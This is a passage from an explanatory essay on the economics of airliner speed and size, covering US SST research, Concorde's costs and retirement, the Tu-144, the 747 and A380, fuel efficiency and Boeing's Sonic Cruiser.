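The National Research Council's *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century* (1992) attributes the cancellation to doubts about economics, the environment and the state of the technology. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that an aircraft built with the technology of the time would have been at best marginal, both economically and environmentally. The campaign best explains why the programme ended in 1971, but weak economics better explains why no manufacturer restarted it.

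### Research from 1971 to 1999

Research continued at a low level, and NASA spent an average of about $10 million a year on it from 1973 to 1979. New wing designs reached lift-to-drag ratios of 9 to 10 in wind tunnels, about 20% better than Concorde's. Engineers also worked on a variable-cycle engine, which could behave like a turbofan at low speed and a turbojet at high speed.

In 1978 Congress asked whether better supersonic airliners would justify more research money. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that manufacturers might sell about 400 between 1990 and 2010, worth $50 billion in 1979 dollars, even if the aircraft flew supersonically only over water. These would replace about 800 subsonic airliners, because a Mach 2 aircraft can carry twice as many passengers a day on long routes as a subsonic one of the same size.

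The estimate depended on someone first developing an SST that was profitable and quiet enough. The study expected the aircraft to burn at least 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile as a subsonic one. Its total operating cost would be about 1.2 times that of a subsonic aircraft with fuel at 50 cents a gallon, and about 1.5 times at $2 a gallon, in 1978 dollars. A manufacturer would also have to spend around $2 billion on development and $5 to 7 billion on starting production, more than any one company could afford. But the study's charts showed the costs of supersonic and subsonic aircraft converging over time. No manufacturer built the aircraft during the 20 years the estimate covered.

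NASA's work on SSTs stopped in 1981 but resumed later in the decade, after President Reagan promoted a "new Orient Express" that would fly at up to Mach 25. Engineers soon found that even a Mach 8 airliner would spend most of its flight speeding up and slowing down. NASA settled for Mach 2.4 in its High-Speed Research programme, which developed technology for an airliner to carry 300 passengers 5,000 miles. Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney took part.

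The researchers made progress on engines and high-temperature materials, and concluded that they could keep damage to the ozone layer small. They also expected the engines to meet the airport noise limits in force when the programme began. But regulators were likely to tighten those limits before the airliner could enter service, and it would still have cost more per seat-mile than subsonic aircraft. NASA ended the programme in 1999.

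## Concorde: built, flown for 27 years and retired

Britain and France completed a supersonic airliner, Concorde, while the United States abandoned its own. Concorde first flew in March 1969 and carried passengers at Mach 2 from January 1976 to October 2003. It flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. Only 14 entered service, and the only buyers were British Airways and Air France, both then state-owned.

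### The committee and the treaty

By 1956 the major airlines were buying the 707 or the DC-8. Sir Cyril Musgrave, the senior official at Britain's aviation ministry, saw no point in developing another subsonic airliner, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. He thought Britain had to build a supersonic one or leave the market. That year a committee of manufacturers and government researchers began to study the idea. In March 1959 it recommended an airliner that would carry about 150 passengers across the Atlantic nonstop at 1,200 mph or more.

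Owen's *Concorde* (2002) records a 1998 meeting at which many of those involved explained their decisions. Nick Gardner, who prepared the government's cost estimates from 1964, said the committee had forecast a development cost of £75 to £95 million and a market of 150 to 500 aircraft. He recalled that its members were mostly engineers and included no economists. When economists examined the project, none of them found any chance of recovering the development cost. Sir Philip Jones, who ran the project for the government in the early 1970s, said its backers had assumed that everybody would always pay for speed. The success of the 707 made that easy to believe, but the 707 had also lowered the cost per seat-mile.

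In November 1962 the British cabinet heard that developing Concorde would cost £150 to £170 million and that sales might be well under 170 aircraft. R. A. Butler, who had chaired the review, said he thought they would go ahead and regret it. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, said he would not let President de Gaulle go ahead alone. The British and French governments signed a treaty on 29 November that split the work and the cost equally.

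The treaty had no clause that let either country withdraw, and the people involved gave different reasons for this. Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, said nobody could start something so big with the French on the assumption that it would stop. Eileen Denza, a government lawyer, heard from colleagues that the British wanted to keep the French from backing out. Aubrey Jones, who had first suggested the partnership in 1959, hoped a joint project would be hard for the Treasury to cancel.

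Britain's new Labour government tried to withdraw from the Concorde project in October 1964 without consulting the French first. Its lawyers warned that France would win in the international court at The Hague and might receive about £200 million, more than twice Britain's half of the 1962 cost estimate. The government gave in after three months. Roy Jenkins, then aviation minister, later heard strong but unconfirmed hints that the French had been about to give in too.

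### Why Mach 2

The choice of speed depended largely on the airframe metal. An aluminium airliner could fly at up to about Mach 2.2, while Mach 3 required steel or titanium, which had caused Lockheed trouble on the A-12. At Mach 2, Concorde's skin reached about 100°C (212°F) and the aircraft grew some eight inches longer. Aluminium alloys could withstand that heat for thousands of flights.

Sid Swadling, who worked on Concorde's structure and engines, doubted that European companies could have built a Mach 3 airliner. He thought they might, with difficulty, have mastered the metals, but not the seals, the fuel tank sealants or the electrical insulation. The engine intakes would also have needed a much faster control system.

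### Wing, intakes and fuel

British and French researchers separately found a fixed wing that worked at both low and supersonic speeds. Boeing later tried to achieve the same thing with a swing wing. Concorde's wing was a slender delta, a long, narrow triangle with sharp leading edges. When the pilot raised the nose to take off or land, air broke away from the wing at those edges and rolled up into a vortex above each side. Designers of ordinary wings try to prevent this separation, but Concorde relied on the extra lift created by the low pressure in the vortices.

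Concorde's shape was still inefficient at subsonic speeds. *Concorde An Engineering Failure*, an essay on a personal website, puts the aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio at Mach 0.93 well below the 707's. Slowing down over land avoided a sonic boom, but it gave up Concorde's speed advantage and was less economical than flying an ordinary jet.

The air supply to the engines was the hardest part to get right. As on the A-12, the intakes had to slow the air before it reached the compressor. Concorde's slowed it to about Mach 0.3 with shock waves positioned by movable ramps. If the airflow broke down, the engine surged and sent a pressure wave forwards. One surge broke the ramps on a prototype. Engineers adopted digital controls, then unusual on an airliner, and spent over 400 hours of test flying on the intake system. The whole flight-test programme took about 5,500 hours, compared with fewer than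 1,500 for the Boeing 747.

An aircraft's centre of lift moves backwards as it passes Mach 1, which pushes the nose down. Concorde corrected this by pumping fuel to a rear tank, which moved the centre of gravity back too, and pumped the fuel forwards again as it slowed down. Deflecting the control surfaces could also have corrected it, but would have added drag. The fuel also absorbed heat from the cabin, the hydraulic fluid and the engine oil on its way to the engines, but after three hours at Mach 2 it could not safely absorb any more.

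### Where the extra fuel went

The range equation shows why Concorde burned so much fuel. The fuel consumption figures below are rounded values typical of the two kinds of engine. Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio is derived from the Office of Technology Assessment's comparison with later wing designs, and the 747's is the NASA estimate. The payload fractions come from Gordon Lewis, a former technical director of Rolls-Royce, who gave 20% as typical of subsonic airliners.

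| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise speed, V (mph) | 1,320 | 560 |
| Fuel per hour for each pound of thrust, c (lb) | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| V ÷ c (miles) | 1,100 | 860 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7.5 | 18 |
| V ÷ c × lift-to-drag ratio (miles) | 8,250 | 15,500 |
| Share of take-off weight burned in 3,450 miles of cruise | 34% | 20% |
| Payload fraction | 6% | 20% |
| Fuel burned for each pound of payload (lb) | 5.7 | 1.0 |

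At Mach 2, Concorde's engines could sustain a pound of thrust for 1,100 miles on a pound of fuel, further than a 747's engines could. But Concorde had much more drag for its weight, with a lift-to-drag ratio less than half the 747's, so it burned nearly twice as much fuel per mile for each pound of aircraft as the 747 did.

Concorde's small payload made the gap much wider. To cruise for 3,450 miles, the range the 1959 committee had asked for, Concorde had to burn fuel equal to 34% of its take-off weight, while the 747 needed 20%. Payload as a share of take-off weight was 14 percentage points lower on Concorde than on the 747, which matches the difference in fuel. Concorde also needed fuel for its climb and reserves, so fuel made up half of its 400,000 lb take-off weight and payload only about 25,000 lb.

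The gap in fuel use between Concorde and the 747 was smaller per seat than per pound of payload, because a 747 also carries a lot of freight. The Office of Technology Assessment gives 2,450 British thermal units per seat-mile for wide-body jets around 1980, which is about 0.13 lb of fuel. If a 100-seat Concorde burned 170,000 lb of fuel on a 3,450-mile flight, it used 0.49 lb per seat-mile, nearly four times as much as a wide-body. At that rate, the flight used 1,700 lb of fuel per seat, or 3,400 lb per passenger if half the seats were empty.

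The small payload also left little room for error. According to Lewis, the airline had to leave five passengers behind if the engines burned 1% more fuel than planned or if each engine was 150 kg overweight. Airlines can fly an ordinary airliner on shorter routes if it misses its targets, but they had no use for a Concorde that could not reach New York.

### The bill and the vanishing orders

Gardner gave an example of how the weight grew. The aircraft became so heavy that it needed bigger wheels, which no longer fitted inside the wing. The designers added a bulge to make room, but the extra drag meant the aircraft needed more fuel, a heavier structure to hold the fuel, and then bigger wheels again. Engineers redesigned Concorde at least twice, and each aircraft eventually cost about four times as much to build as they had expected.

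In a 1967 paper, Peter Champion of the British Aircraft Corporation, one of Concorde's two main manufacturers, compared the project with earlier ones and predicted a final weight of 400,000 lb. The final weight was 405,000 lb. Champion's managing director told him to tear up the paper but later accepted it.

By 1973 the estimated development cost had reached £1,065 million, six or seven times the 1962 estimate, according to San José State University. Inflation accounted for about a third of the increase, extra development work for another third, and mistakes in the first estimates for a fifth. Excluding inflation, the cost was still nearly five times the original estimate.

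Sixteen airlines had reserved 74 Concordes by 1967. Sir George Edwards, who led the British Aircraft Corporation, privately called these "phoney orders" because they only held places in the delivery queue. He was more hopeful in public. According to a recollection published as a letter in FlightGlobal, he said in December 1971 that the world might need 1,500 Concordes and later versions by the end of the century.

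Pan American and TWA dropped their reservations in January 1973, and the other foreign airlines followed. The oil crisis began nine months later, so expensive fuel did not cause the cancellations, though it made a recovery less likely. Derek John, who was in charge of marketing Concorde, blamed delays. He believed that Pan American, Qantas and Japan Airlines had been serious customers, but every few months he had to tell them that the aircraft would be later still. The planners had assumed that Concorde could compete if its fares were about 20% higher than those of 1960s jets, but the airlines had since bought 747s, and Concorde compared less well with those.

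By the end of 1973 even the manufacturers expected to sell only about 40 Concordes. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023), which draws on government archives, reports that they then asked for another £150 million to make the aircraft quieter and give it more range, and promised at least 130 sales. Officials from five parts of the British government did not believe them and advised building only 14 for airlines. In July 1974 the British and French leaders agreed to complete the 16 production aircraft already under way, two of which never entered service, and to build no more.

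The economist David Henderson, who had worked at the Ministry of Aviation, published the best-known assessment in 1977. He estimated that Concorde and a British programme of nuclear reactors had together lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, 12 to 13 times what all British universities spent on research and development. Henderson blamed engineers inside the government, who dominated the advice to ministers, and a civil service culture that kept doubts within departments. Kelsey largely agrees about the 1960s but finds that by 1970 officials were telling ministers plainly that Concorde made no economic sense. Two ministers left most of this advice out of their papers for the cabinet.

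### In service

British Airways first flew Concorde to Bahrain, and Air France first flew it to Rio de Janeiro, because New York would not yet accept the aircraft. Concorde was no louder than a 707, as its designers had promised, but airport noise standards had become much stricter. The airlines won access to New York in the American courts in late 1977.

Other routes were hard to find. British officials wanted Concorde to fly to Singapore at supersonic speed over southern India, where its sonic booms would have disturbed some 25 million people. India offered to consider this if Britain allowed supersonic flights over its own territory. From 1979 the American airline Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas at subsonic speed, but it ended the service after 17 months because it was unprofitable.

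In its early years each British Airways Concorde flew an average of 2.6 hours a day, about a third of the 7.5 hours planned, which greatly raised the cost of each flight. British Airways and Air France together filled slightly under half their Concorde seats in the first years. Across the North Atlantic they filled about 70%, at up to three times the average economy fare, but only the London to New York route made money.

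### British Airways' profits

British Airways had paid about £160 million for its first five Concordes. In 1979 the government let it write off that cost and gave the two airlines the unsold aircraft. In return, the government was to receive 80% of any future surplus from Concorde, but there was none. The government also kept paying the manufacturers to support the aircraft in service.

In 1982 British Airways' chairman, John King, gave the head of the Concorde fleet, Brian Walpole, two years to make it profitable. Walpole said it took two and a half. His team ran the fleet almost as a separate airline, concentrated on New York and charter flights, and raised fares. The fleet had no rival in London, because the government had stopped trying to sell Concordes to other airlines. In 1984 British Airways bought the spare parts for £16.5 million, took over the support costs and was released from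 the 80% agreement.

Fares in the later years therefore covered the cost of flying Concorde and keeping it in service, but the profits excluded the purchase price and all development costs. Jock Lowe, who managed the fleet in 1998, argued that the purchase price made little difference. Support cost over £10 million in the first year, about as much as financing the aircraft would have, so he thought the profits could have justified a price of £30 to £35 million for each aircraft. Lowe had an interest in this conclusion, and outsiders could not check his argument because he called the detailed figures commercially sensitive.

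Even if he was right, the project could not have paid for itself. He estimated that each aircraft cost at least twice the £35 million price to build, and perhaps three times, so the manufacturers would have lost at least £35 million on every sale. A longer production run would have reduced the unit cost, but there were no buyers for the extra aircraft.

### The retirement

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal as it took off from Paris. A tyre burst, and a piece of it struck the wing and ruptured a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Engineers had known that the tyres were vulnerable. Two years earlier, the former test pilot Peter Baker had described how runway debris could damage them and mentioned a "very unpleasant incident" on an earlier Air France departure from Washington.

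The authorities suspended Concorde's certificates of airworthiness in August. The airlines then added protective linings to the fuel tanks, fitted stronger tyres and shielded some of the wiring. On 11 September 2001, British Airways flew a trial with its own staff as passengers, which some accounts treat as the return to service. Paying passengers returned on 7 November 2001, when far fewer people were flying.

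In April 2003 Air France and British Airways announced that they would retire Concorde. Air France stopped flying it at the end of May, and British Airways carried its last Concorde passengers on 24 October.

The best-supported explanation for Concorde's retirement is the cost of keeping such a small fleet in service. Airbus had inherited responsibility for Concorde from the original manufacturers, and it was becoming more expensive to keep engineers, spare parts and safety approvals for a dozen ageing aircraft. Once Air France decided to stop flying Concorde, British Airways faced maintenance and parts bills nearly twice as high. These costs were a delayed result of selling only 14 aircraft.

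Weak demand was the next factor in Concorde's retirement. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) attributes the retirement to the crash and the fall in air travel after September 2001, and says most Concorde flights were half empty. Air France had already struggled for years. It dropped its Washington service in 1982, and Jenkins said in 1998 that the French were less keen than the British to keep Concorde flying. The airlines could have paid a larger support bill if the aircraft had been full.

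The crash probably mattered less. It grounded the fleet for over a year and drove away some passengers, but the airlines then paid to modify the aircraft, which they would hardly have done if they had expected to abandon them. Old age is the weakest explanation, because before the crash British Airways expected the airframes to last until 2006 and possibly 2012. It is less certain which of the first two causes mattered more, because they reinforced each other and the airlines did not publish full accounts for Concorde.

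### The Tupolev Tu-144

The Soviet Union built the only other supersonic airliner to carry paying passengers. The Tu-144 looked much like Concorde and flew first, on 31 December 1968. But it lacked Concorde's carefully twisted wing and advanced intakes, and its early engines needed their afterburners throughout the cruise. Concorde used its afterburners only to take off and to accelerate through Mach 1. As a result, the first Tu-144s could fly about 1,600 miles, compared with about 4,000 for Concorde. The Tu-144's cabin was so loud that passengers had to pass notes to each other.

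One Tu-144 crashed at the Paris air show in 1973. The state airline, Aeroflot, carried passengers on the Tu-144 between Moscow and Alma-Ata from November 1977 but stopped in June 1978, after another crash. Later versions had better engines and more range, but Aeroflot did not resume passenger service. The Soviet Union also found that the aircraft burned too much fuel for the load it carried, even though it had no noise campaigners or shareholders to satisfy.

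### The Concorde fallacy

In the 1970s the biologist Richard Dawkins and others began to use the name "Concorde fallacy" for the common mistake of continuing with something because of what has already been spent on it. Economists call such past spending a sunk cost. Suppose a government has spent £700 million on an aircraft, needs another £200 million to finish it and expects to earn £150 million from sales. Finishing it would lose a further £50 million. The £700 million should not affect the decision, because it cannot be recovered whether or not the aircraft is finished.

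Finishing a bad project can make sense once much of the money has been spent, because less remains to be paid. In the same example, a government that had already spent £800 million of the £900 million total would need to spend only £100 million more to earn its £150 million. It should finish the aircraft, even though it should never have started. Governments therefore benefit from points at which they can review a project and stop early. In 1973 a parliamentary committee criticised the decision to carry Concorde through in a single stage, without such points.

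Some of what officials said about Concorde sounds like the sunk cost fallacy. Kelsey describes a June 1970 Ministry of Technology paper that estimated cancelling the project would save about £150 million. The paper warned that if the government waited for the Mach 2 test flights of 1971, it would in effect be committed for good, because it would have spent so much more by then.

But most of the arguments for continuing were about the future. Ministers worried about damages under the treaty, relations with France while Britain was trying to join the European Economic Community, the survival of Rolls-Royce, and jobs. About 21,000 people in Britain were working on Concorde in April 1974, according to Hansard (1974), the record of debates in Parliament. Lord Rothschild, who led the government's policy review staff, called the aircraft a commercial disaster in 1971 and said it should never have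 been started. His staff still advised continuing, for political reasons.

Some of these reasons were weak. Foreign Office officials had said in 1970 that withdrawing would do little harm to the European negotiations. By 1974 the government's lawyers thought Britain could escape the treaty, because the price of oil had jumped and the foreign orders had disappeared. Denza said that the leaders finished the 16 aircraft because of politics, prestige and commitment. Of these, only commitment resembles the Concorde fallacy, the mistake of continuing a project because of what has already been spent on it.

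## The Boeing 747 and Airbus A380: growth in size, and its end

In April 1966, eight months before the US government chose Boeing to build the supersonic 2707, Pan American ordered the 747 from Boeing. The airline wanted a subsonic jet two and a half times the size of the 707, which it hoped would cut the cost per seat by 30%. Both companies saw the 747 as a stopgap because they expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance passenger traffic before long, and Boeing gave the 2707 priority. The 747's designers expected most of the aircraft to end up as freighters, so they put the cockpit above the main deck to let the nose swing open for cargo. Boeing thought it might sell about 400.

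The 747 entered service on 22 January 1970. It had about 366 seats in a typical layout, compared with 141 to 189 in a long-range 707, and its take-off weight was more than twice the 707's. Traffic growth slowed just as the 747 arrived, and airlines flew many of them half empty. American Airlines took out seats to make room for a lounge with a piano. But no supersonic airliner replaced the 747, and Boeing built 1,574 747s before it stopped production in 2023.

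The largest airliner more than doubled in size in 1970 with the Boeing 747, then grew by only about 40% over the next 37 years. The Airbus A380, which entered service in 2007, has about 525 seats in a typical layout.

### Why size lowers the cost of a seat

A 500-seat airliner needs two pilots and one landing slot, the same as a 180-seat one. It can also have less fuselage skin per seat. Making a fuselage 26% bigger in every direction doubles its volume but increases its surface by only 59%. If seats can fill the extra volume, there is 21% less skin per seat to build and to push through the air.

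The same enlargement puts the wing at a disadvantage because it doubles the aircraft's weight but adds only 59% to the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to carry 26% more. The designer must either enlarge the wing further, which adds weight, or accept faster landings.

This may be partly why size has saved so little fuel. *Fuel efficiency of commercial aircraft* (Peeters, Middel and Hoolhorst, 2005) cites an analysis of jets' fuel-efficiency gains from 1960 to 2000, which attributed 69% to engines, 27% to aerodynamics and only about 5% to everything else, including size. Larger aircraft must therefore have saved money mainly on other costs, such as crew.

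### Airports, empty seats and engines

Airports generally expect the largest airliners to fit into an 80-metre square, and the A380's wingspan is just under that limit. The drag from producing lift falls with the square of the wingspan, so a 10% longer span would cut it by 17%. Peeters and colleagues report an estimate that the A380 could have burned up to 11% less fuel with the most fuel-efficient wing. Folding wingtips would have saved nearly as much, and Boeing has since put them on its 777-9.

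A big aircraft is also cheaper per passenger only if the airline can fill it. Suppose a flight costs $100,000 with a 500-seat aircraft and $66,000 with a 300-seat one. Each seat costs $200 on the larger aircraft and $220 on the smaller one, a saving of 9%. But the larger aircraft needs 455 passengers to match the cost per passenger of a full smaller one. With 350 passengers, it costs $286 per passenger. The airline could instead fly the smaller aircraft more often, or to more cities, which many travellers prefer.

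The number of engines also mattered, because an airliner must be able to keep climbing if one fails during take-off. If climbing takes 100,000 lb of thrust, each engine on a four-engine aircraft must produce 33,300 lb, while each engine on a twin-engine aircraft must produce the full 100,000 lb. The 747's first engines produced about 43,500 lb, so an aircraft of its size needed four. By the early 2000s, a single engine on the largest Boeing 777s produced 115,000 lb.

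Safety rules had also kept most twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of an airport. From 1985 regulators extended the limit to 120 minutes and then 180 for reliable types, which opened most ocean routes to twin-engined aircraft. Airlines could then fly 300 or more people across an ocean with two engines to maintain instead of four.

### The A380 forecast

Airbus launched the A380 in December 2000 with a budget of $10.7 billion. Earlier that year, Airbus and Boeing had published 20-year forecasts, which Jasper compared in *Flight International*. The outcome column gives approximate figures for 2019.

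| | Airbus | Boeing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger traffic in 2019 (billion passenger-kilometres) | 7,990 | 8,056 | 8,700 |
| New very large passenger aircraft by 2019 | 1,235 | 330 | 240 A380s |

Boeing and Airbus forecast almost the same traffic, and actual traffic exceeded both forecasts. The companies disagreed about how airlines would carry it. Boeing expected passengers to want direct and frequent flights, which favour smaller aircraft. Airbus thought that passengers cared more about price, and that big Asian cities would remain hubs for intercontinental travel. It also doubted that crowded airports could handle many more flights. Kingsley-Jones reports that Boeing expected the number of flights to grow by over 120% and Airbus by about 95%.

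Airbus's vice-president for market forecasts, Adam Brown, named Japan Airlines as the biggest potential customer for very large aircraft, with a need for more than 100, but the airline never bought an A380.

The gap between the forecasts may be smaller than the table suggests. Jasper counts aircraft with at least 500 seats, but Kingsley-Jones gives the same Airbus total for aircraft with more than 400 seats. Boeing forecast 740 passenger aircraft of the 747's size or larger, and even that was far too high. Boeing sold only 48 passenger versions of its last 747 model, the 747-8.

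An outsider in 2000 had some reason to trust Airbus. Boeing had a commercial interest in criticizing the A380, and it had been wrong to dismiss Airbus's first airliner and later its 150-seat jet, which had sold over 2,600 by then. Airbus also had a strategic motive for building the A380, because it did not want to leave the market for the largest airliners to Boeing.

According to FlightGlobal, Airbus based its business case for the A380 on about 650 orders over 20 years. It delivered 251 aircraft, 123 of them to Emirates. Wiring problems delayed the first delivery by about two years, and development cost an estimated $25 billion, which Airbus never recovered.

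In February 2019 Emirates cut its A380 order by 39 aircraft and ordered 70 smaller twin-engined aircraft instead. Airbus (2019) announced that it had "no basis to sustain production", and delivered the last A380 in December 2021. By October 2026 airlines had received about 1,800 Boeing 777s, 1,300 Boeing 787s and 740 Airbus A350s, all with two engines.

Besides its size, the A380 was handicapped by engines a generation older than those of the 787, which entered service four years later. According to ATC News' *A380Neo* (2026), Emirates president Tim Clark says a new version with modern engines and materials would cost 25% less to operate. He would order at least 100. Airbus wants 250 orders before it restarts production, which is almost exactly the number of A380s it originally delivered.

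Clark also says an airline needs 50 to 70 A380s to operate them profitably, and no airline except Emirates ever had more than 24. He has an interest in persuading Airbus, but Concorde's owners had similar trouble with the fixed costs of a small fleet.

Engineers could have built bigger airliners. The An-225 freighter was heavier than the A380, and the Stratolaunch rocket-launching aircraft, which first flew in 2019, has a wingspan of 117 metres. The A380 could also carry many more people than airlines put in it. In a 2006 evacuation test, 853 passengers and 20 crew left an A380 in 78 seconds with half the exits blocked. The limit on size was economic, like the limit on speed. A larger aircraft cost less per seat if the airline could find enough passengers for each flight, whereas flying faster raised the cost per seat even when the aircraft was full.

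### Which designs the industry copied

The comparison of 143 airliners by Frenken and Leydesdorff, which covers 1913 to 1997, also shows where growth in size led. They took six figures for each aircraft (engine power, wingspan, length, take-off weight, speed and range) and divided each figure by each of the others, which gives 30 ratios per aircraft, and then divided each ratio by the sum of all 30. The distance between an earlier aircraft with shares p and a later one with shares q is

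I = Σ qᵢ × log₂(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ).

If the later aircraft has the same proportions as the earlier one, every q equals its p and the distance is zero. With only two ratios, a change in shares from 50:50 to 60:40 gives a distance of 0.029 bits.

Convergence can be measured by averaging each aircraft's distance from all those introduced in the five years before it. A low average means that the new design followed existing practice. The averages fell in the 1940s and 1950s as propeller airliners converged, and the Douglas DC-6 of 1951 had an average of 0.029 bits. They fell again in the 1980s and 1990s, about 30 years after the 707, as jets converged on a twin-engined design.

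The study classifies the 747 as a niche monopoly, meaning it resembled earlier aircraft but few later designs copied its proportions. It found that the 777 followed from the twin-engined 767.

The results depend heavily on the units. In the worked example for the DC-3, which uses kilograms and metres, the ratios of weight to length and weight to wingspan make up 74% of the total, while the ten ratios that involve speed make up about 6%. If the weights had been in tonnes, the two dominant ratios would have added almost nothing to the total. The study is therefore better evidence about how airliners grew than about why they stopped getting faster.

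### What kept improving

While speed stayed level and size grew slowly, flying became much cheaper and safer. American passengers paid about 6 cents a mile on domestic flights in 1960, which is over 50 cents in 2019 prices. In 2019 they paid about 14 cents, not counting baggage fees. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Airlines carried about 100 million passengers in 1960 and more than 4.5 billion in 2024.

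New jets also became more fuel-efficient. Hameed and Rutherford (2025), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, modelled the jets delivered each year. The average new jet of 2024 burned 43% less fuel than that of 1970 to carry a tonne one kilometre, an improvement of about 1% a year. Efficiency improved quickly in the 1980s, hardly at all from 1990 to 2005, and quickly again from 2015 to 2019 as airlines received new models such as the A350.

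From 2020 to 2024 the average got slightly worse. The pandemic changed the mix of aircraft that airlines bought, and manufacturers introduced only four new types, compared with 17 in the previous five years. Boeing plans no new type after the 777X until the mid-2030s. Airlines can still save fuel by filling more seats. *2024 aviation emissions efficiency gains vs. rising totals*, from the airline trade association IATA, reports that carbon dioxide emissions per tonne carried one kilometre fell by 3.7% in 2024, mainly because airlines filled more seats.

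### How much fuel have jets saved?

Boeing's *Fuel efficiency through the jet age* says that the industry has cut fuel use per journey by 80% since the 1960s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 1999 report put the reduction at 70% per seat. In a study commissioned by a European environmental group, Peeters and colleagues argued that such figures depend on which aircraft is used as the baseline. The 70% figure starts from the Comet 4, the redesigned Comet of 1958, which burned unusually large amounts of fuel and sold poorly. They found a saving of 55% when they started from the 707, and almost none when they started from the last piston-engined airliners.

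As a rough check using their data, the table divides the fuel each aircraft can carry with a full payload by the distance it can then fly and by its maximum number of seats. The calculation counts reserve fuel as burned.

| Aircraft | Year | Fuel (kg) | Distance (km) | Seats | Fuel per seat-kilometre (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed L-1649A (piston) | 1956 | 18,200 | 8,704 | 102 | 20.5 |
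| Boeing 707-320 | 1959 | 58,315 | 6,108 | 189 | 50.5 |
| Boeing 777-200 | 1995 | 52,130 | 5,684 | 440 | 20.8 |

The comparison also depends on seating. With the roomiest layouts in the same data, 58 seats in the Lockheed and 305 in the 777, the 777 uses 17% less fuel per seat-kilometre than the Lockheed. The 777's advantage over the 707 hardly changes with seating, at 56 to 59%.

The 707 is the fairest starting point for measuring progress in jets, because it sold well and flew at about the same speed as its successors. Piston airliners are a better baseline for measuring how much extra fuel the jump in speed required. Airlines accepted more than double the fuel use per seat in exchange for much faster aircraft, and manufacturers needed about 40 years to bring it back down to the level of the piston airliners. Fuel costs rose proportionally less than fuel use, because jets burn kerosene,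 which is cheaper than aviation gasoline.

### The limit on useful range

The size of the Earth limits how much range an airline can use. The Earth's circumference is about 40,000 km, so no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart by the shortest route. An airliner needs somewhat more range than that to allow for headwinds and reserves. For example, flying 20,000 km at 560 mph into a steady 50 mph headwind is equivalent to flying about 22,000 km in still air.

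The longest scheduled nonstop flight in 2026, from Singapore to New York, covers about 15,300 km, or 77% of the maximum. Qantas plans to fly from Sydney to London, about 17,000 km, or 85%. Its A350-1000ULR flew more than 20,000 km on its July 2026 test flight, though without a normal load of passengers.

The last few thousand kilometres of range take a lot of fuel, because an aircraft burns fuel to carry the fuel it will need later. An illustrative airliner cruises at 560 mph with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 and burns half a pound of fuel an hour for each pound of thrust. By the range equation, it would burn 16% more fuel on a 20,000 km nonstop flight than on two 10,000 km flights with the same load, ignoring the extra take-off and climb. It would also be 32% heavier at take-off than on either shorter flight. Qantas will put only 238 seats in its A350-1000ULRs, while other airlines fit well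 over 300 in the standard A350-1000.

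## The Boeing Sonic Cruiser: airlines choose between speed and fuel

On 29 March 2001, three months after Airbus launched the A380, Boeing stopped work on a larger 747 and proposed a faster airliner instead. The Sonic Cruiser, as Boeing soon called it, would carry 200 to 250 passengers at up to Mach 0.98, or about 650 mph at cruising height. Boeing (2001) said customers had made it very clear that they would "strongly value" such an aircraft. In December 2002, before formally offering the Sonic Cruiser for sale, Boeing dropped it for a slower, more economical design that became the 787.

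### What Boeing offered

The Convair 990 had already failed to overcome the steep rise in drag near Mach 1, so Boeing abandoned the usual airliner shape. The Sonic Cruiser had a large triangular wing, two engines at the back and a pair of small wings near the nose. According to Associated Press' *Boeing boasts of Sonic Cruiser’s speed, efficiency* (2002), it would fly at 41,000 to 49,000 feet because slower aircraft would hold it up at the usual heights.

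Boeing considered ranges from 6,000 to more than 10,000 nautical miles for the Sonic Cruiser. In June 2001 it promised that the aircraft would save about an hour for every 3,000 miles flown. That is right against an aircraft cruising at Mach 0.80, but the saving falls to 43 minutes against a 747 or 777, which cruises at about Mach 0.85. Boeing's April figures, which were 1 hour 35 minutes saved on a 6,000-nautical-mile route and two hours on 8,000, also work out at about 40 minutes for every 3,000 statute miles.

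Fuel use was the most disputed number. Boeing said in July 2002 that the Sonic Cruiser would burn about as much fuel per passenger as existing twin-engined wide-bodies (Boeing, 2002). Airbus had calculated that it would burn 35% more than an aircraft flying at Mach 0.85, according to Aviation Strategy's *Boeing refines its Sonic Cruiser message* (2001), and a Stanford University case study quotes an Airbus figure of 40%. Both companies had an interest in the answer, and the estimates were never tested because nobody built the aircraft.

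Even on Boeing's figures, the Sonic Cruiser had an awkward rival inside the company. Its fuel economy depended on new engines and on a structure made mostly of carbon-fibre composites, and the same technology would save more fuel in a slower aircraft. Boeing had designed one as a reference against which to judge the Sonic Cruiser. Norris, who covered the project for *Flight International*, reports that the reference design would burn about 10% less fuel than the Sonic Cruiser and 17 to 20% less per passenger than a Boeing 767-300. If the 10% also applies per passenger, the Sonic Cruiser would have used

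0.80 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.89 to 0.83 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.92

of the 767's fuel, a saving of 8 to 11%. An airline could therefore have the extra speed or roughly double the fuel saving. Part of the difference came from the engines. The slower aircraft could use a bypass ratio of about 10, while the Sonic Cruiser needed a smaller fan and a ratio of about 6.

### The journey from door to door

A passenger's journey also includes time on the ground, which a faster aircraft does not shorten. If G is the number of hours on the ground, D the distance flown and V the speed, the whole journey takes

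G + D ÷ V.

The table covers a 3,450-mile trip, about the distance from New York to London, with five hours on the ground: one hour to reach the airport, two and a half hours there before take-off, and an hour and a half from landing to the final destination. It does not account for the slower climb and descent.

| Speed (mph) | Time in the air | Door to door | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 570 | 6 h 3 min | 11 h 3 min | – |
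| 650 | 5 h 18 min | 10 h 18 min | 45 min |
| 1,140 | 3 h 2 min | 8 h 2 min | about 3 h |

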